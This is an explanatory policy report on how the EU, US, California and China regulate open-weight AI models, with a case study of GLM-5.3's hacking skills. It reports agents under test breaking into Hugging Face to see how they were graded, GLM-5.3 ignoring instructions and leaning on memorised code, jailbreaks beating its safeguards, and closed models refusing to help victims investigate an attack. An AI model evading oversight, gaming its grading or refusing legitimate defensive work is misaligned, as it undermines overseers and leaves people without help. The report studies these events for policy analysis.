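The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these duties, interprets them. It normally considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations in training) and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A provider's duties depend on the type of model:

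| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
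| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption removes only the duties to document the model and appoint a representative. The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent about the model. Releasing a model under an open licence reveals little about its training data, so the two duties concerning data still apply.

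To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies to get extra permission. Llama 4's licence appears to fail because it requires extra permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer may sell optional support, but collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the data is used only for the model's security.

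The Commission allows some safety conditions. A developer may verify users' identities before a download, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows no such bans, so a licence can be open source under the AI Act without meeting that definition.

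### Systemic risk

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

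Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations times the number of weights the model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. MiniMax's M4 uses 66 billion weights per token, so training it on more than about 25 trillion tokens would pass the threshold. The larger gpt-oss model is probably below the threshold. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. That gives 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15, or 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, though the Commission would also count compute used to generate private training data.

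A developer that publishes a model with systemic risk must reduce the risk from downloaded copies, which filters on its own servers cannot do. It must also protect the weights from theft until it publishes them. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so they could have to withhold the weights.

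### When does someone who alters a model become its provider?

The Commission's general test is whether the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose a Breton-language association in France downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of Breton text. The original has 30 billion weights, uses all of them for every token, and learned from 10 trillion tokens. With the same estimate as before:

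- Original training: 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- Threshold for the association: a third of that, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 30 billion × 50 million = 9 × 10^18 FLOP

The association is below the threshold by a factor of about 67,000 and would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to reach it. The association can therefore publish its Breton model without taking on a provider's duties.

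If the association cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a fixed threshold. For an original model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22, which is about 3,700 times what the association used. For one with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP. If the association became a provider, it would have to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the altered version did too, and the association would have to notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

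The compute rule exempts thousands of hobbyists from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, far less than a third. Someone who removed a model's safeguards this way and republished it would stay below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because it describes the threshold as indicative and the guidelines do not bind courts.

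The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as removing refusals. A worst-case fine-tuning test is a good way to predict those effects.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Act's exception for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices, so the ban matters to people who publish tools for making sexual deepfakes, however little computing they used. It is less clear whether a file of weights alone counts as a "system".

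### Can a regulator recall published weights?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and request measures such as recalling a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

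The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests are an early stage of enforcement, and their effect on the release of weights is not yet known.

A recall can completely withdraw a hosted model, but it can only stop the developer of an open-weight model from supplying more copies. The threat of a fine may matter more, because it gives the developer a reason to test the model properly before publishing it.

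### The United States: monitoring, voluntary review and the Accord

In a July 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the federal government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. The government would collect and evaluate evidence about risks, then act if the evidence justified it. NTIA also pointed out that restrictions work best on models not yet widely released. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, but his administration also favoured open models and encouraged developers to publish them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

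Federal policy became more cautious in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework that gives the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

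The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced. Most open-weight models are some months behind and would fall outside that description, but developers cannot be sure. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

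OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but signing it created no legal duty. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and it mentions possible future laws. The companies promise four levels of checks, some by outsiders and some by their own boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to meet deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

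Basu and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions no separate rule for open weights. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published open-weight models, so their auditors could check such a release beforehand. Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers did not sign the commitments.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the estimate above, M4 would exceed California's threshold only if MiniMax had trained it on more than 250 trillion tokens. A group that fine-tunes someone else's model is not covered unless it uses that much compute itself.

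Every covered developer must publish a report about a new model by the time the model is released. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as a release, so the law applies to open weights as well as hosted access. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and report how they assessed catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

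SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold weights. But if a company has written that it won't publish the weights of a model above a certain danger level, the promise is enforceable, so a cautious company may face stricter legal limits than one that promised less. A company can weaken its promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

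An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. How California applies the milder law could influence rules elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026).

*The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would define unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Nobody needs authorisation to obtain weights that a developer has published, so this part of the definition would cover leaks but not misuse of a public model. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model.

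### What can export controls still reach?

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. American rules generally exclude technology that its owner has published, since foreigners can obtain it anyway. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

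Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at points where a government can stop or slow access, such as hosted access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

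The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to comparable models being available elsewhere. The order's legal basis was debatable because the weights stayed on the provider's servers and customers received only answers. The order still cut off access quickly, which no order could do for downloaded copies.

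Governments can also limit the use of large models by controlling the chips they run on. At four bits per weight, a model the size of M4 takes up about 1,370 gigabytes, so it would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to data centres abroad that rent computing to others (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule covers countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more.

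Chip controls can limit how many copies of a huge model a foreign group runs, but they do little to restrict a model that fits on a gaming computer. They may also encourage the releases that worry American officials. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies with few chips struggle to serve users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the hardware.

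A government could require a licence before developers first publish a model's weights. Just Security, a law and policy journal, warns that this would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. In the United States, such a rule would also raise a constitutional problem.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before publishing something. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to post encryption software online. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the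 government relaxed its rules.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. On this view, banning the publication of weights is more like banning the distribution of a dangerous device than banning a book.

Lawfare, the legal journal that published this argument, also published an article with the opposite conclusion, that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and limits no more speech than necessary. A ban on weights that would help people build a biological weapon might pass this test, but a ban on all models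 above a certain size would be harder to justify.

The disagreement depends partly on whose speech a model contains. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle. Everyone at OpenAI might reject that opinion, so it is hard to call the answer a message from the company. The article accepts that weights have some constitutional protection, but not enough to rule out safety laws. Its example is less helpful when a researcher publishes weights for colleagues to study, because the researcher is then trying to communicate something through the weights themselves.

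*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers weights probably unprotected by the First Amendment but still classifies restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, because the law is unsettled. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and prove that the film was unprotected. If a licensing office for weights followed the same procedure, a ban would be more likely to survive in court, but the office would need evidence of danger before the release.

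Disclosure laws may also face legal challenges because they compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case.

### China: open release with limits under discussion

In a speech at a conference in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Beijing has detailed rules for AI services hosted in China, and could use legal or informal pressure to stop a company from publishing weights.

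Cheung and Wang give several reasons why the Chinese government supports open weights. Chinese banks, ministries and the military can run the models offline, without depending on a provider that could cut them off. Chip makers can adapt their products to a published model. Foreign developers also improve the models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power.

Some Chinese scholars want limits that rise with a model's capabilities. At a meeting of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

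- For basic models, developers would register the release with the authorities.
- For frontier models, they would undergo a security assessment and face export controls.
- For core technology that affects national security, they would generally not publish at all.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Both proposals would require developers to withhold some weights, but neither is law. The Commerce Ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

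According to Cheung and Wang, officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Such an offence would help a company keep its weights private, but would not obviously apply to a company that chose to publish them.

The export controls in Chen's proposal would matter most for a model's first release. If the Chinese government treated a worldwide upload as an export, the developer of a frontier model might need permission before publishing it. Officials could then refuse or delay the release, whereas the American government has no formal power to block publication.

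### Would any of these rules stop a dangerous release?

Suppose a developer's worst-case test shows that its model would help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the developer wants to publish the weights anyway.

In the EU, a developer's duties depend first on the type of model. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must reduce that risk, and the Commission can intervene. If withholding the weights is the only measure that works, the developer may be legally required not to publish them, though no court has settled this. These duties do not apply to a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. A model like Evo 2 would probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models because it generates DNA sequences instead of language, images or video.

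In the United States, the developer could decline the federal review and publish. If SB 53 covered it, the developer would have to disclose the required information, and a large company would also have to follow its own framework. In China, officials could press the developer to withhold the weights, but no published rule in force specifies in advance which weights must stay private.

The EU also has an advantage in timing. Once a developer knows that training a model will take more than 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission. This can happen months before training ends. The release doesn't need the Commission's approval, but the Commission has time to ask for test results while only the developer has the weights.

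## What did the release of GLM-5.3 show about harm and benefit?

Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and let anyone download the weights about two weeks later. No published rule in China required the company to keep them private. Outside testers rate GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking up to that time. They broadly agree on what it can do, but there is much less evidence about what people have done with it.

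### The announcement and the two-week wait

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training its previous model, GLM-5.2. On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had let the model practise finding software flaws in controlled environments, so the gain was only partly an accident. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the surprise was how much the model also improved at exploiting such flaws.

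Z.ai's own test results show the difference between the two skills:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming known flaws, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Average progress towards a full exploit, 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

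GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws. It was well behind them at turning flaws into attacks, but still far ahead of other open-weight models. Kimi K3, the open-weight model closest to it in general ability, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench.

KrASIA reports that Z.ai planned to use the two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen safeguards. The company limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme. Other customers could apparently use the rest of the hosted model, since the DeepLearning.AI article lists the model's subscription and API prices.

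*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua University, Nankai University and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in trials held before the announcement.

Z.ai's page for the weights has test scores and instructions for running the model. It doesn't describe what the company checked during the two weeks, what it found or what it changed as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any finding would have stopped the release.

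Z.ai already knew about the danger, so the two-week wait could help only by giving the company time to improve the safeguards or giving others time to repair software. Two weeks is short for repairs, since software makers usually get 90 days' private notice.

Z.ai had not announced a licence for GLM-5.3 when it launched it. It had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and did the same with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model it released that August. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights of GLM-5.3 once they were public.

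GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. At four bits each, they take up about 377 gigabytes, so running the model requires at least five GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most home users don't have that hardware, but a criminal group could rent it. The model's Hugging Face page soon listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

### What outside testers found

The US agency CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI described the model as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

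Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%, compared with 56, or about 14%, for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least six successes about half the time. The result is therefore consistent with equal skill, but also with a real difference of a few percentage points.

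Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3's safeguards would stop an attacker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

This comparison is more informative about the hosted version of GLM-5.3 than about downloaded copies. Even if the model had scored 0%, those copies would have been protected only until someone removed the refusals. The weak safeguards still matter, because an unskilled attacker does not need to remove them.

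Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust cheap open-weight models, but other testers support its main findings. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, just over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which fits CAISI's estimate of the gap. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the previous model's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits. Fasano and colleagues go further, concluding that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to attackers, but this is a judgement about how people will use the model, which the tests did not measure.

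In October the security research firm Irregular published a test of longer attacks. Pogorelec (2026) describes its 13 scenarios, which draw on real incidents, in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. GLM-5.3 had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. It completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

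GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Irregular used the version that Z.ai officially released, so whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the safeguards during the two weeks did not make the model refuse these attacks.

Irregular also found that memorised code made some scores less trustworthy. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect what changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were always there. Closed models relied on memorised code too. GLM-5.3 also kept reproducing memorised code in tests that explicitly forbade it.

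Japan's AI Safety Institute published a fourth assessment on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures.

Reassuring results from official tests can quickly become outdated. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. The DeepLearning.AI article cites this result as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after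 the two institutes published it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skill. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that testers looked for the closed model whose results an open-weight model matched, then counted the months between the two releases.

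GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on a set of 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It was also tested on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

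AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack defenders who would notice an intruder, so a model that does well there could fail against a well-protected company. But AISI did little to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Later estimates for GLM-5.3 fall within the same range:

| Tester | Model | Estimated gap |
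|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, November | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Barry made the third estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains. These testers used different tasks, so readers cannot tell from the numbers whether the gap grew or shrank between July and November.

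AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. People with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of similar skill, but they could easily use up that time. In an invented example, defenders use a new closed model to find a flaw 45 days after its release, the maintainer takes 60 days to write a fix, and users take another 40 days to install it, finishing on day 145. If a comparable open-weight model comes out after seven months, they have about two months to spare. If it comes out on day 130, attackers have 15 days to find the same flaw on machines that are still exposed. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would cover nearly all of those 15 days, but would make little difference to a flaw that the maintainer had not begun to fix.

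The preparation time also directly helps only those who have access to the closed model, such as the organisations in Project Glasswing.

AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With the savings, a volunteer project could scan more of its code, and an attacker could scan more targets.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gave supporters of open weights one of their best examples. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models, hundreds of its agents gained access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

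According to Axios, Hugging Face said that leading American models refused to help its engineers investigate the attack because of their guardrails, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, adds that the engineers ran the model locally, used it to analyse the attack and traced abnormal behaviour. Wei, a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, attributes the refusals to security rules that could not distinguish the attacker from the victim.

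This account does not fully support Wei's headline. GLM-5.2 helped people understand and respond to an attack, which is different from stopping one. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, so it had a reason to publicise the story. The incident happened a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so it is not evidence that releasing that more dangerous model was worthwhile.

The release does show that safeguards can block the victims of an attack as well as attackers, because a request to explain attack code looks much the same from either. A victim with a local copy of the model doesn't have to persuade a provider to help, and can keep stolen passwords and customer records off other companies' servers.

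Vetted access could solve part of this problem. A closed model might have helped Hugging Face if the company had already been approved for an account with fewer safeguards. But a company in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval, and most companies don't know in advance that they will need it. OpenAI had also kept the attacking models' weights private, and that did not prevent the attack.

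### The dispute over open release

By then a political argument was already under way. Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of American models, and reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to open-source software that now supports most of the internet and systems used by the US military. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

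Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". Preventing American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones carrying out cyberattacks.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. But Amodei also reads the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He disputes both claims and thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would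 take years.

Amodei instead proposes mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The rule would also apply to Anthropic's own products, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors. It would probably still affect open models more, because a developer that wants to publish weights can't respond to a bad result by adding filters on its servers, as the provider of a closed model can. He doesn't specify in the statement which result should block a release. An American rule could not have made Z.ai submit GLM-5.3 for testing, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with China's cooperation.

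Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the letter less than a month earlier. A company can consistently support open weights in general and oppose publishing the most dangerous models, but then the dispute is about which models are too dangerous to publish, and the slogans on both sides don't address that.

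Critics fear that such warnings will concentrate power. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say this could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The warnings can still be true even if the companies benefit from them, and in this case CAISI and Irregular found much the same abilities as Anthropic did. But the critics' concern is reasonable, because if only a few closed models could do advanced security work, their owners would choose who gets help defending themselves, and on what terms.

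Others think the argument comes too late. A July article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on securing their own systems and those of companies. The measured gap of a few months gives this view some support, but it is also a reason to care about delay, because governments and companies can't secure everything at once and an extra three months would let them repair more.

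### Lambert's reply and "Black October"

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, challenged the warnings most directly. In a post on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert argued that little had visibly changed. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert concluded that even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", though attacks, which were already increasing, would have increased faster.

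Lambert also noted that opponents of open release had made a prediction that could be proved wrong. In April, one podcast host had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. According to Lambert, GLM-5.3 made that level of ability available to everyone, and no disaster followed.

Within weeks there was a wave of critical security flaws known as "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by the earlier post, but was "nervous about it". Lambert conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period in which companies have to change how they build and maintain software, but still expected people to get through it by fixing urgent problems as they arise.

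Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list more security incidents from a few weeks in November or shortly before. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.34 billion. Intruders broke into the password manager 1Password, and a breach at the hosting company Fireworks affected its customers Cursor and Uber. As of early December, no public report appears to connect any of these incidents to GLM-5.3.

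In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The attack happened before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so the attackers could not have been running a downloaded copy of that model.

Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, even if the visitor didn't click on anything. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, so the exploit is only one step of an attack. But writing the exploit may well have been the hardest step for someone without the skill to do it.

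The best figures on defensive use come from Z.ai. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service Z.ai launched that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Finding flaws is useful if maintainers fix them, but a count of discoveries doesn't show how many they have fixed. Z.ai also made these discoveries before it published the weights, so hosted access could have produced the same ones. Publishing the weights adds a benefit when people who could not or would not use Z.ai's servers find flaws with the model, but nobody has counted what they found.

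### Why missing attributions prove little

The public will learn that someone used GLM-5.3 in an attack only if the victim notices the attack, investigators identify the model, and somebody publishes the finding. Any of these steps can fail. Intruders may stay hidden for months, victims often prefer not to disclose attacks, and code isn't labeled with the model that wrote it.

Hosted models make the second step much easier. Anthropic could describe a spying campaign that used Claude because the attackers sent their requests to its servers. Saxe contrasts such cases with attackers who run a model privately in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Their requests leave no record with a provider. Public reports will therefore tend to show more misuse of closed models than of open ones, even if criminals use both equally.

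A lack of public reports linking attacks to GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence that none happened if investigators would often name the model. In a hypothetical case, criminals carry out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3 in its first five weeks, and each attack has a 3% chance of being publicly attributed to the model in that time. The chance of no attributions would be 0.97^10, or about 74%. Someone who initially thought ten attacks and no attacks were equally likely should then put the chance of no attacks at 1 / (1 + 0.74), or about 58%, only eight percentage points higher than before. If each attack had a 30% chance of attribution, the figure would rise to 97%.

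Nobody knows the true rate, but for privately run models it is probably closer to the first figure. Lambert's observation is better evidence against the most extreme forecasts. If attackers had shut down power grids or hospitals across several countries, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was used.

The many flaws announced in October are also weak evidence of harm. Companies announce a flaw when someone reports it or when they fix it, so the number of announcements rises when defenders get better tools as well as when attackers do. Lambert interprets reports that emergency security teams were overstretched as a sign of "the system working". Security researchers could also search for flaws with other strong models that autumn, including closed ones, so even a real increase in attacks might have little to do with GLM-5.3.

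Even a confirmed case, such as police finding GLM-5.3 on a criminal's server, would leave open whether the same person could have managed with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 scored much higher than those models on tests of building exploits, which suggests that some attacks would have failed with them. Researchers could check this by giving the older models the same targets that attackers had breached with GLM-5.3, but they would need detailed records of real attacks, which companies seldom share.
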